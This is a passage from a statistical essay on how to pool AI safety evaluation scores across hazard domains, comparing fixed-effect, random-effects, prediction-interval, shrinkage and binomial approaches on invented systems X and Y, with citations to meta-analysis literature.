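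For system X the modification hardly matters. It changes nothing with the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$, where $q$ is already above 1, and it widens the interval by about 0.4 points in total with the Hedges value. The very unequal precision of the domains also matters less than it seems, because the interval depends on $v_i + \tau^2$, which differs by only 5% between misinformation and privacy with the Hedges value. But Röver and colleagues simulated data from the normal model and left out rare events, so their error rates may not hold for domain scores close to 100%.

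*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) applied the modified interval to AI models that return a choice or a score and can serve as automated judges. For one of these models, Jev, labelling an option "B" instead of "A" changed the probability of choosing it by +3.9 points on humour, −1.6 on helpfulness and −0.5 on summaries. The pooled effect was 0.57 points, with an interval of −6.60 to 7.75. Telling Jev that earlier readers had preferred an option had effects of 13.5, 13.7 and 12.7 points on the three tasks, with an interval of 12.04 to 14.65. Three tasks can therefore give a usefully narrow interval if their results agree, but when they disagree, the average can be near zero even though the label influences every task.

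Recent advice mostly favours Hartung-Knapp. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends it as the primary method. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, consider it a suitable replacement for the normal interval, but they want analysts to be ready to defend it and to report conventional results alongside it. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* proposes two further intervals that were shorter in its simulations and closer to their stated coverage.

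### Prediction intervals

An interval for $\mu$ doesn't show how much the domains differ. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) illustrate this with two data sets that have the same pooled estimate and standard error, and therefore the same usual summary. One consists of eight real trials with no detectable heterogeneity, and the other of 80 invented studies whose results differ widely in size and direction. A doctor would draw different conclusions from the two.

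They propose reporting a *prediction interval*, a range for the true effect in a new study similar to those in the analysis. For safety scores it is a range for the true score in a new domain. The new score differs from the estimated mean because true scores vary, with variance $\tau^2$, and because the mean itself is uncertain, so the interval is

$$\hat\mu_{RE} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

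With six domains, the multiplier $t_4$ is 2.78. Using the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$, the square root is 10.1 points and the interval runs from 53.6% to 109.9%. Privacy scored 40%, and its own 95% interval, 30.4% to 49.6%, lies entirely below that range. This should be a warning sign, because the evaluator used the privacy score to compute the interval that excludes it. With the Hedges $\tau^2$, the interval runs from 15.0% to 145.8%. On the logit scale, it runs from 8.3% to 99.8%. Those endpoints are possible scores, but the interval rules out almost nothing because six domains that differ this much give little information about a seventh.

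The choice of $k-2$ degrees of freedom is a compromise. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that it has no convincing theoretical basis, and that the R package metafor uses the normal multiplier, 1.96, by default. Using 1.96 would narrow system X's DerSimonian-Laird range to 61.9% to 101.6%. An evaluator should therefore name the formula as well as the software.

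Mátrai and colleagues also point out that, contrary to a common misreading, a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. Any single interval may cover far more or far less. In a scenario with seven studies and an $I^2$ of 71%, intervals from most methods covered only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average. A method based on repeated simulation averaged close to 95% even with three to five studies. But with five highly variable studies, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a minority covered only 20% to 60% and brought the average down to about 95%.

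*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which the treatment would have a relevant benefit or harm. A safety evaluator could likewise report the share of similar domains in which the true score would fall below some minimum. For system X and a minimum of 70%, the estimated share from the fitted distributions is 10% with the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$, 32% with the Hedges value and 23% on the logit scale. These estimates are rough because they ignore the uncertainty in the mean and in $\tau$, but readers can understand them without knowing what $\tau$ is.

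Some reviewers use the prediction interval to decide whether to pool. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is and what causes it, calculated a range of $2\tau$ either side of the pooled logit, converted its ends to percentages, and did not pool when they were more than 10 percentage points apart. System X's range, calculated the same way, is 27.6% to 99.2%. The 10-point limit is arbitrary, but any reasonable limit would rule out pooling system X's scores.

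### Whether a list of hazards can be a population

The estimand $\mu$ is the mean of a population of domains, and it isn't obvious that such a population exists. Evaluators typically choose domains such as misinformation and privacy by consulting policies, laws and past incidents, so the domains are not a random sample from a larger set.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in medicine. In the classical interpretation, the observed effects come from an imaginary, infinite population of similar effects. They reject the idea that the studies are a random sample, since researchers design new studies in light of old ones. The model assumes only that the *effects* behave like independent draws from one distribution.

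Higgins and colleagues prefer to justify the random-effects model by *exchangeability*. Before seeing the results, the analyst expects the true effects to differ but has no reason to expect any particular one to be larger than another. Formally, the joint distribution of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ stays the same under any reordering of the subscripts. Under broad conditions, this judgement lets the analyst treat the effects as independent draws from a common distribution. Exchangeability describes what the analyst knows, so it requires no sampling mechanism, which Higgins and colleagues regard as a substantial philosophical advantage.

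On this view, a fixed list of hazards can qualify if the evaluator has no reason to expect higher scores on one hazard than another. The evaluator can check this by imagining that the domain names were shuffled before the test. If swapping "privacy" and "misinformation" would change the expected scores, the domains are not exchangeable. It would for many evaluators, who may have seen earlier systems do worse on privacy, or may know that the privacy prompts come from experts trying to break the system while the misinformation prompts come from ordinary users.

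Higgins and colleagues allow a weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, in which the domains are exchangeable after the model accounts for known differences. An evaluator could include prompt difficulty as a predictor and apply the random-effects model to the differences that remain. This is reasonable with 40 domains, but with six, one predictor uses up much of the information about $\tau$.

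Treating the domains as exchangeable removes the objection that nobody sampled them, but it doesn't make $\mu$ worth estimating. If the six domains are the complete list, uncertainty about other domains is irrelevant to a user or regulator. $\mu$ and the prediction interval are useful if the evaluator expects users to face hazards outside the list, but they apply only to hazards that the evaluator would have judged similar to the tested ones.

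A further assumption is that true scores are normally distributed. Higgins and colleagues call this a strong assumption that analysts usually make without convincing evidence. Five of system X's scores are between 70% and 98% and the sixth is 40%, which looks skewed, but six values are too few to establish the shape of a distribution. Higgins and colleagues mention heavier-tailed, skewed and mixture distributions as alternatives, but these need many large studies. Without any assumption about shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 95% of true scores lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, which is 97 points either side for a $\tau$ of 21.8 points.

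Mátrai and colleagues found in simulations that skewed or two-peaked true effects made little difference to the average coverage of prediction intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but they simulated differences between group means, which, unlike safety scores, have no ceiling at 100%.

The model also assumes that a domain's sampling variance is unrelated to its true score. Proportions violate this assumption because their sampling variance depends on the true proportion, and *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* notes the same concern for small medical studies. For system X, the high-scoring domains therefore still get slightly more weight. This raises the estimate 1.8 points above the equal-weight mean with the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$ (81.8% versus 80.0%), but only 0.4 points with the Hedges value.

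Finally, the model can't separate real differences between domains from differences in bias. Higgins and colleagues write each study's effect as a true effect plus a bias, and the estimated $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ include both. The lenient judge in the earlier example raised the privacy score far more than the misinformation score, which made the domains look more alike than they are. A random-effects analysis of the reported scores would therefore overestimate $\mu$ and underestimate $\tau$.

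### Shrinkage of single domain scores

The two-level model also gives a new estimate for each domain, which lies between the domain's own score and the pooled mean:

$$\hat\theta_i = (1-B_i)\,y_i + B_i\,\hat\mu_{RE}, \qquad B_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. $B_i$ is the share of the domain's total variance that comes from sampling error, so noisier scores shrink more strongly towards the mean. Shrinkage makes sense because an extreme score is partly due to luck, and the true score is probably less extreme. If the model is right, these estimates have the smallest expected squared error across the domains.

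For privacy, $v_i$ is 24. With the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$ of 87, $B_i$ is 22%, and the estimate moves from 40% to 49%. With the Hedges $\tau^2$ of 474, $B_i$ is 5%, and the estimate moves only to 42%. The misinformation estimate stays within 0.1 percentage points of 98% in both cases.

Shrinkage raises the score for privacy, the weakest domain, by nine points, and the whole increase comes from a value of $\tau^2$ that is probably far too small. The usual 95% interval around the shrunken score, 40.5% to 57.5%, excludes the score that system X actually achieved. An evaluator who investigates any domain with a shrunken score below 45% would not investigate privacy.

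The effect is larger for a domain with fewer prompts. Suppose system X had given 10 safe responses to only 25 privacy prompts, and the pooled mean and $\tau^2$ stayed the same. The 40% score would become 62% with the smaller $\tau^2$ and 47% with the larger. A developer could therefore make a weak domain look better by testing it less. Shrinkage may still reduce the average error over all domains, but for safety, an overestimate in the worst domain usually does more harm than an equal error in the best one. An evaluator who publishes shrunken scores should put the raw scores and the numbers of prompts beside them.

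### Models fitted to the counts

Several of these problems come from reducing each domain to a percentage and a variance. A *binomial-normal model* uses the counts of safe responses, $s_i$, directly:

$$s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \text{logit}(\theta_i) \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

For each candidate $\mu$ and $\tau$, the software calculates the probability of each domain's count, averaged over the normal distribution of true scores. It multiplies these probabilities across domains and searches for the values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ that make the observed counts most probable. The model doesn't use a separate $v_i$, so there is no need to add a half count to a domain with no failures. The binomial distribution also accounts for the link between score and precision, and no estimate can exceed 100%.

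A *beta-binomial model* replaces the normal distribution of logits with a Beta distribution of the true scores themselves, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After the test, the estimate for a domain is

$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{\alpha + s_i}{\alpha + \beta + n_i}$$

The distribution between domains therefore acts like $\alpha+\beta$ extra responses, of which $\alpha$ are safe. A Beta distribution with a mean of 80% and the Hedges variance has an $\alpha$ of about 1.9 and a $\beta$ of about 0.5, so it adds only 2.4 responses. The estimate for privacy moves from 40% to 40.9%. A new domain with 50 safe responses out of 50 gets an estimate of 99.1%, with no special treatment.

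In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply a Bayesian version of the binomial-normal model to AI evaluations. One example uses results for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the questions would give about 78%, because most are about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domain estimates, with an interval that spans both.

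Moving away from the item-pooled rate is a clear improvement if the evaluator cares equally about coding and reasoning, but a plain average of the two scores also achieves this. Luettgau and colleagues object that averaging the domains first would not give a reliable standard error. That is true for a claim about a wider population of domains, but the standard error for the average of just these two can be calculated directly from their sampling variances.

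They also compare the model's 95% interval for each domain with a single conventional standard error, find the intervals much wider, and present this as protection against overconfidence. Simple 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the Bayesian ones, because partial pooling has very little to correct when there are thousands of questions.

In another example, Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, collecting 11,650 results, with about 10 attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial model with one success rate for each combination of conditions predicts more tasks with mixed results. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary within each combination, scored better on a measure of expected predictive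 accuracy for new data. Safety evaluators who run each prompt several times may see the same pattern, with some prompts almost always producing a harmful response and others never doing so.

The GAIA model also includes each task's difficulty level and how much reasoning the AI model used. It therefore assumes only partial exchangeability, which is easier to defend than treating easy and hard tasks alike.

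### Priors on tau

The choice of prior for $\tau$ can matter even with more than a handful of studies. Higgins and colleagues re-analysed 14 studies that compared how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. With a uniform prior on $\tau$, the prediction interval for the difference was −0.12 to 0.84. With another common prior meant to be uninformative, it was −0.008 to 0.73.

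Luettgau and colleagues argue that priors are defensible because analysts state them openly and others can criticise them. They add that evaluators usually know something in advance, for example that an easy evaluation will produce higher scores than a hard one. The argument is sound for priors in general, but a known difference in difficulty is also evidence against exchangeability, and the model should include difficulty as a predictor.

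They describe the priors in their coding and reasoning example as mildly informative, yet the prior for the standard deviation between domains gives a 95% chance that it is below 0.2 logits. The logits for coding and reasoning are 1.8 apart. This prior does little harm when each domain has thousands of questions, because the data outweigh it, but it would matter for system X's smaller domains. By an approximate calculation, it would reduce $\tau$ from about 1.4 logits to 0.5 and raise the privacy estimate from 40% to between 47% and 48%.

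The beta-binomial model that Longjohn and colleagues fitted to an image-recognition benchmark has a similar feature. They gave $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each, to allow a wide range of prior counts, but large counts imply that the true scores hardly vary between tasks. Under this prior, the chance that the standard deviation between tasks exceeds 5 points is less than 1 in 20,000. Clear differences between tasks would outweigh the prior, but ambiguous differences among a few small tasks might not. A prior that looks vague for one parameter can be very informative about another, so an evaluator should convert it into a range for $\tau$ in percentage points before using it.

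Medical researchers can base their prior for $\tau^2$ on past meta-analyses. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* fits a model to a large collection of them and gives a distribution for $\tau^2$ in a future one. The distribution for a general setting has a median of 0.03 and a 95% range of 0.0002 to 5.16, and there are more specific versions for different types of outcome and treatment. These values describe medical effects, so they don't apply to safety scores. An evaluator who has tested 20 earlier systems on the same domains could estimate $\tau$ for each in the same way and use the distribution of those estimates as the prior for the next system.

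## When the two estimates diverge

For system X, the fixed-effect estimate is 95.3% and the random-effects estimate, with the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$ of 87, is 81.8%. Both are averages of the same six scores, so the whole gap comes from the weights. Write $a_i$ for domain $i$'s share of the fixed-effect weight and $b_i$ for its share of the random-effects weight. Then

$$\hat\mu - \hat\mu_{RE} = \sum (a_i - b_i)\,y_i$$

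Each set of shares adds up to 100%, so the differences $a_i - b_i$ add up to zero, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the gap between the two estimates unchanged. Measuring scores from 81.8% makes it easier to see which domains produce the gap.

| Domain | Score minus 81.8 | Fixed-effect share minus random-effects share | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | +16.2 | +44.9% | +7.3 |
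| Malicious use | +13.2 | +2.8% | +0.4 |
| Hate speech | +10.2 | −7.7% | −0.8 |
| Self-harm | +3.2 | −13.1% | −0.4 |
| Professional advice | −11.8 | −13.5% | +1.6 |
| Privacy | −41.8 | −13.3% | +5.5 |
| Total | | | +13.6 |

Misinformation and privacy account for nearly all of it. Fixed-effect pooling gives the best domain much more weight and the worst domain much less.

A second form of the formula shows what a gap requires. Each fixed-effect weight, $1/v_i$, equals the random-effects weight, $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$, multiplied by $1 + \tau^2/v_i$. Substituting this into the fixed-effect average gives

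$$\hat\mu - \hat\mu_{RE} = \frac{\tau^2 \,\text{Cov}(1/v_i,\ y_i)}{1 + \tau^2\,\text{Mean}(1/v_i)}$$

where the mean and the covariance use the shares $b_i$ as weights. For system X the covariance is 10.0 and the mean is 0.73, which again gives 13.6 points. The gap is zero if $\tau^2$ is zero, if all the domains are equally precise, or if precision and score have no covariance.

If system X's domain scores were equally precise, both estimates would be 80.0%, but this is unlikely because privacy would need about 12 times as many prompts as misinformation. A zero covariance is easier to overlook. For example, two domains with a sampling variance of 1 could score 90% and 70%, and two with a sampling variance of 9 could score the same. Both methods would give 80%, although the domains clearly differ, and the standard errors would be 0.7 points for fixed-effect pooling and 6.6 for random-effects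 pooling. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that the domains share one true score.

The two estimates also diverge when $\tau$ is small. With system X's scores and sampling variances, a $\tau$ of 1 point would put the estimates 2.4 points apart, and a $\tau$ of 3 points would put them 7.7 points apart. As $\tau$ grows further, the gap approaches 15.3 points, the distance from the fixed-effect estimate to the equal-weight mean.

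*What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* describes the independence of weights and effects as a central assumption of meta-analytic models. It treats correlation coefficients as the worst case, because their standard error is a function of the correlation itself. The standard error of a proportion also depends on the proportion, and in system X the larger numbers of prompts in the high-scoring domains add to the dependence between weights and scores.

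Chance errors in the estimated variances can also make the pooled mean look more precise than it is. Doncaster and Spake (2017), in *Correction for bias in meta-analysis of little-replicated studies*, simulated averages of 20 ecological studies with 3 to 20 observations each, and these errors made the variance of the pooled mean about 20% too low. The biases were about the same under fixed-effect and random-effects pooling, so switching models doesn't fix them.

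### Ten times as many misinformation prompts

Suppose the evaluator tests system X with 5,000 misinformation prompts instead of 500, and the system again responds safely to 98% of them. All six domain scores stay the same, but the sampling variance of the misinformation score falls to a tenth. That score's share of the fixed-effect weight therefore rises from 63% to 94%, which raises the fixed-effect estimate from 95.3% to 97.6%.

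The random-effects estimate rises only from 81.8% to 82.0%, because misinformation's total variance was already almost entirely $\tau^2$ and extra prompts can reduce only the sampling variance.

The new fixed-effect interval is 97.2% to 98.0%, and the old one was 94.4% to 96.3%. Two evaluators could measure identical scores in every domain and still publish overall intervals that don't overlap, just because one of them had more misinformation prompts.

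### System Y and a reversed ranking

Now add a second invented system, Y, tested with the same number of prompts in each domain.

| Domain | System X | System Y (safe responses) | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 98% | 470 of 500 | 94% |
| Malicious use | 95% | 372 of 400 | 93% |
| Hate speech | 92% | 279 of 300 | 93% |
| Self-harm | 85% | 184 of 200 | 92% |
| Professional advice | 70% | 90 of 100 | 90% |
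| Privacy | 40% | 88 of 100 | 88% |

System Y's $Q$ is 4.5, just below the 5 that sampling error alone would produce on average. Its DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$ is therefore zero, and its two estimates are the same.

| Summary | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Random-effects | 81.8% | 92.9% |
| Item-pooled rate | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Equal-weight mean | 80.0% | 91.7% |

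X is ahead of Y on the fixed-effect estimate and behind Y on the other three. The fixed-effect lead is 2.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, so an evaluator using the usual test would call X significantly safer, even though X does worse in four of the six domains, including privacy, where it trails by 48 points.

Part of X's lead comes from using different weights for the two systems, as in the retraining example. Misinformation gets 63% of the weight for X and 36% for Y. If the evaluator applies X's weights to both systems, X leads 95.3% to 93.5%, but with Y's weights, Y leads 92.9% to 91.1%. Averaging the six differences with inverse-variance weights puts X ahead by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The fixed-effect ranking therefore depends on the choice of weights, which few readers would think to ask about.

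Random-effects pooling has the same inconsistency. Privacy gets 14.3% of the weight in X's overall score and 3.9% in Y's, because the estimated $\tau^2$ is 87 for X and zero for Y. The Q-profile interval for Y's $\tau$ runs from 0 to 4.9 points, but the inconsistency does little harm here because Y's domain scores are so close together that any value of $\tau$ would put its pooled score between 91.7% and 92.9%.

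Y leads by 11.7 points, with a standard error of 1.5, when the six tested domains are counted equally. X would be the safer choice for users who send mostly misinformation prompts and almost no privacy prompts. The fixed-effect ranking applies to those users, and an evaluator who publishes it should be able to say who they are.

### The same scores on the logit scale

Pooling logits and converting the results back gives 83.9% for the fixed-effect estimate and 87.0% for the random-effects estimate. The gap is smaller, and the fixed-effect estimate is now the lower of the two.

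The order reverses on the logit scale because the fixed-effect weight there is $n\,p(1-p)$, whereas on the percentage scale it is $n/(p(1-p))$. A score near 100% therefore lowers a domain's weight instead of raising it. Misinformation's share of the fixed-effect weight drops from 63% to 8%, and privacy's rises from 1% to 20%. The lower-scoring domains now have the most precise logits, so the covariance in the gap formula is negative.

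Converting the average logit back to a percentage also gives a different result from averaging the scores themselves. Suppose a system scores 50% in one domain and 98% in another. The odds of a safe response are 1 to 1 and 49 to 1. Averaging the logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The mean of the two scores is 74%. If users send 500 prompts in each domain, they should expect about 260 unsafe responses, but a reader who treated 87.5% as the overall rate of safe responses would expect 125. Above 50%, each further step along the logit scale adds fewer percentage points, so the converted mean is always higher than the mean score when the scores differ and all lie in that range.

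We can separate the two effects for system X by taking the weights from the logit scale and applying them directly to the percentages.

| Calculation | Fixed-effect | Random-effects |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, with percentage-scale weights | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| Percentages, with logit-scale weights | 77.4% | 79.9% |
| Logits, converted back | 83.9% | 87.0% |

Changing the weights lowers the fixed-effect estimate by 18 points, and the conversion then raises it by about 6. The random-effects weights are nearly equal on both scales, so almost all of the change from 81.8% to 87.0% comes from the conversion. An evaluator can't get an expected rate of safe responses from either figure in the bottom row without further calculation.

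On the logit scale, System Y's estimate is about 92.5% under both methods, higher than X's. The ranking therefore reverses only when scores are pooled with fixed-effect weights on the percentage scale.

The evaluator should choose the scale before the test, according to what the overall figure is for, rather than by which one makes the domains agree best. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the current Cochrane Handbook, acknowledge that an inappropriate measure can create heterogeneity. But they generally advise against picking the most consistent measure for the data at hand, because this may make the pooled result look more precise than it is.

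### Objections to random-effects weights

Random-effects pooling moves system X's estimate close to the equal-weight mean, but statisticians have criticised the method's weights for two opposite reasons.

Shuster (2010), in *Empirical vs natural weighting in random effects meta-analysis*, thinks random-effects weights aren't equal enough. The standard formulas treat study sizes as fixed, but Shuster considers them random, because each study drawn from the population brings both a true effect and a sample size. If the two are related, any weight that depends on size pulls the average towards the effects found in large studies. He concludes that only an unweighted mean is safe for estimating the mean of the study effects. The average effect per patient is a different quantity, and he recommends estimating it with weights proportional to sample size. He also recommends that researchers revisit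 all publications that used the usual random-effects weights.

Shuster's two targets correspond to the equal-weight mean and the item-pooled rate. The item-pooled rate has a more natural meaning in medicine, where the sample consists of patients, than in a safety test with arbitrary prompt counts.

The importance of the first objection depends on $\tau^2$. If the estimated $\tau$ for system X had been 3 points instead of 9.3, the random-effects estimate would have been 87.6%, which is 7.6 points above the equal-weight mean instead of 1.8. A low estimate of $\tau$ therefore brings back much of the tilt towards high-scoring domains that random-effects pooling was supposed to remove.

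Henmi and Copas, also writing in 2010, thought random-effects weights were too equal. They were concerned with publication bias, the tendency of small studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. The small studies that do appear exaggerate the effect, and random-effects pooling gives them more weight than fixed-effect pooling does. Their method centres the confidence interval on the fixed-effect estimate but computes the interval under the random-effects model, as Henmi, Hattori and Friede explain in *A confidence interval robust to publication bias for random-effects meta-analysis* (2020).

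The change can be substantial. *Alternative weighting schemes in the random-effects model* (Viechtbauer, 2016) describes 23 trials of St John's wort for depression. Random-effects weights gave a ratio of 1.75 between the extract and the placebo (interval 1.43 to 2.12), while the Henmi-Copas method gave 1.40 (1.09 to 1.80). A worked example in the R documentation, metafor's *Henmi & Copas (2010)*, uses 16 trials of acupuncture for nausea after surgery. There, the Henmi-Copas method moves the pooled log odds ratio from −0.68 to −0.51 and the upper end of the interval from −0.29 to −0.03, so the benefit is only just significant.

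Viechtbauer partly defends the usual weights because, under the random-effects model, they give approximately the most precise unbiased estimate of the mean. By that standard, small studies get the weight they should. But any other fixed weights also give an unbiased estimate under the model, and weighting by $1/v_i$ often loses little precision. An analyst who suspects publication bias can therefore use $1/v_i$ and accept a somewhat larger variance in exchange for less bias.

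Both parts of this defence assume that a study's true effect is unrelated to its precision. Viechtbauer also considers weights of the form $1/v_i^\lambda$, which show how much the result for system X depends on that assumption. Under the model, the pooled score estimates the same mean whatever the value of $\lambda$, but for system X it rises from 80.0% with $\lambda = 0$ to 90.5% with $\lambda = 1/2$ and 95.3% with $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ increases further, the pooled score approaches 98%, the score of the most precisely measured domain.

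Shuster's objection fits domain scores better than the Henmi-Copas argument does. A single evaluation that reports every domain it tested has no missing results, so selective publication did not cause privacy's low score, and moving weight from privacy to misinformation does not correct any bias. The Henmi-Copas argument would apply to pooling published scores from many developers if those developers released results from small tests only when the results were good.

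### Fixed-effect weights with a wider interval

Two other methods keep the fixed-effect estimate and change only its standard error.

The economists T. D. Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos developed *unrestricted weighted least squares* (UWLS), the correction used earlier to multiply system X's fixed-effect variance by 39.5. The evaluator divides each domain score by its standard error and regresses the results on $1/SE_i$ without an intercept. The slope is the fixed-effect estimate, and ordinary regression software automatically multiplies its variance by $Q/(k-1)$.

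*IVhet*, short for inverse variance heterogeneity, comes from Suhail Doi and colleagues. It adds $\tau^2$ to each sampling variance, as the random-effects model does, but only when calculating the standard error:

$$SE_{IVhet} = \sqrt{\sum a_i^2\,(v_i + \tau^2)}$$

| Method | Estimate for system X | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | 95.3% | 0.5 | 94.4% to 96.3% |
| UWLS | 95.3% | 3.1 | 89.2% to 101.5% |
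| IVhet | 95.3% | 6.3 | 83.0% to 107.7% |
| Random-effects, normal interval | 81.8% | 4.0 | 74.0% to 89.6% |

UWLS multiplies every domain's standard error by the same factor, while IVhet adds the same between-domain variance to every domain's sampling variance. Under UWLS, misinformation's standard error rises from 0.6 to 3.9 points and privacy's from 4.9 to 30.8, so UWLS still treats misinformation as a fairly precise measurement of the overall mean. Under IVhet, both domains have a standard error of about 10 points. Misinformation has 63% of the weight, so its standard error largely determines the width of the pooled interval. Because the weights are so unequal, the IVhet interval is about as wide as if the evaluator had averaged two domains instead of six.

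The random-effects weights minimise the variance under the shared model, so the IVhet standard error is never smaller than the random-effects one. *Length-of-Stay in the Emergency Department and In-Hospital Mortality*, a medical review, applied IVhet to its comparisons, and every result that had been significant under random effects lost its significance. Henmi and colleagues note that IVhet uses the normal multiplier, 1.96, whereas the Henmi-Copas method derives its multiplier from the distribution of the estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in $\tau^2$.

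*Using structural equation modeling for network meta-analysis* points out that the UWLS interval is narrower than the fixed-effect one when the variance factor is below 1. System Y's factor is 0.9, so its interval is about 5% narrower. With only six domains, scores that happen to lie close together are weak evidence that the sampling variances are too large.

Proponents argue in *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* that UWLS matches random-effects pooling under ideal conditions and does better when there is publication bias. Stanley and other colleagues found that UWLS scored better than random effects on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between models, in most of 67,308 Cochrane meta-analyses.

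Hong and Reed (2026), in *Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?*, tested that second finding by simulating 108,000 data sets that resembled the Cochrane ones. When the random-effects model was the true one, AIC and BIC selected it less than 10% of the time because the data sets were small. The methods' pooled estimates were almost equally accurate, but their intervals differed in accuracy. Across all the simulations, 95% intervals contained the true mean 93.4% of the time with random effects, 89.9% with fixed-effect pooling and 85.6% with UWLS. Hong and Reed recommend random effects for general use.

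That is good evidence about intervals when precision and effect are unrelated, as they were in the data Hong and Reed generated. It is weak evidence about system X, where the main problem is the centre of the interval. Neither the UWLS nor the IVhet interval contains the equal-weight mean of 80.0%.

### Diagnosing a gap

An evaluator who finds a gap between the two estimates can start by plotting each domain's score against its fixed-effect weight. Medical reviewers use a similar graph, the *funnel plot*, which plots effects against standard errors, and look for asymmetry as a sign of missing studies. For domain scores, some slope is normal because the variance depends on the score itself through $p(1-p)$. A second plot, of score against number of prompts, shows whether test size also contributes.

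In both X and Y, the domains rank in the same order by score as by weight, with one tie in Y. But X's scores span 58 points and Y's span 6, so the two estimates are far apart for X and could not differ by more than 1.3 points for Y.

The next step is to leave out one domain at a time and recalculate everything, including $\tau^2$.

| Domain left out | Fixed-effect | Random-effects | Gap (points) |
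|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.6 |
| Misinformation | 90.8% | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| Malicious use | 95.4% | 78.0% | 17.4 |
| Hate speech | 95.7% | 79.1% | 16.6 |
| Self-harm | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.7 |
| Professional advice | 95.6% | 84.0% | 11.6 |
| Privacy | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |

Misinformation is the only domain with much influence on the fixed-effect estimate. Leaving out privacy, where system X fails most often, raises that estimate by barely half a point but raises the random-effects estimate by eight points, which closes more than half of the gap between them. Deeks and colleagues warn against excluding studies because of their results and recommend showing the analysis with and without an outlier. In a safety report the outlier may be the most important finding, so the evaluator should keep privacy in the analysis and investigate it further.

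Finally, the evaluator can repeat the analysis on the logit scale. If the two estimates change order, as they do for system X, $p(1-p)$ explains much of the gap. If the fixed-effect estimate is higher on both scales, the more likely explanation is that domains with more prompts have higher scores.

### Choosing the model by a test on Q

Some analysts use the fixed-effect estimate if $Q$ is not significant and the random-effects estimate if it is. Deeks and colleagues say that analysts should never choose this way, and JBI, which publishes guidance for reviewers of health evidence, also calls it inappropriate. JBI adds that $Q$ should be interpreted very cautiously with fewer than 20 studies, and few safety evaluations cover that many domains.

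Low power is one reason. Another is that a developer could get a higher score under this rule by running a smaller test. If the domain scores stay the same, $Q$ is proportional to the number of prompts. With a twentieth of the prompts and the same scores (ignoring rounding to whole counts), system X's $Q$ would fall from 197.6 to 9.9, below the 5% threshold of 11.07. The analyst would then report the fixed-effect estimate of 95.3%, more than 13 points higher than the 81.8% from the full test.

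The rule can also change the result abruptly. Suppose system Y had responded safely to 82 of the 100 privacy prompts instead of 88. Its $Q$ would be 10.3, and the analyst would report 92.8%, with an interval of 91.5% to 94.1%. With 81 safe responses, $Q$ would be 11.4, and the analyst would report 92.1%, with an interval of 89.9% to 94.2%. Changing one response out of 1,600 widens the interval by two thirds. If the analyst had used either method consistently, the estimate would have moved by about a tenth of a point or less.

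The reported interval is also wrong for the procedure as a whole, because it doesn't account for using the data to choose the formula. And the two formulas estimate different quantities, so a test result would determine which question the evaluator answers.

Deeks and colleagues describe a more practical plan of calculating both estimates and presenting the random-effects one if effects show no relationship with study size. If there is a relationship, both methods are problematic, and it may be reasonable to present both estimates or neither. The second case applies to System X.

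## Pooling across domains in published AI evaluations

Formal pooling across safety domains appears to be rare. Of four recent studies that combine AI evaluation results across domains or tasks, only one covers separate safety domains, and it uses a plain average. The other three apply meta-analytic methods to an automated judge's biases, scores for diabetes advice, and novices' success at laboratory work. Solanke's examples of weighting for composite safety scores, such as equal weights and weights by difficulty, don't include meta-analytic weights. These sources are too few to show how common formal pooling across safety domains is.

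### A plain average of ten safety domains

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 using software from Aymara, Contreras's employer. The software wrote 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, and an AI judge labelled every response safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts after a second AI system found that the judge had applied the policy inconsistently on them. This left 226 prompts, with 20 to 25 per domain. A person labelled 226 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 93%.

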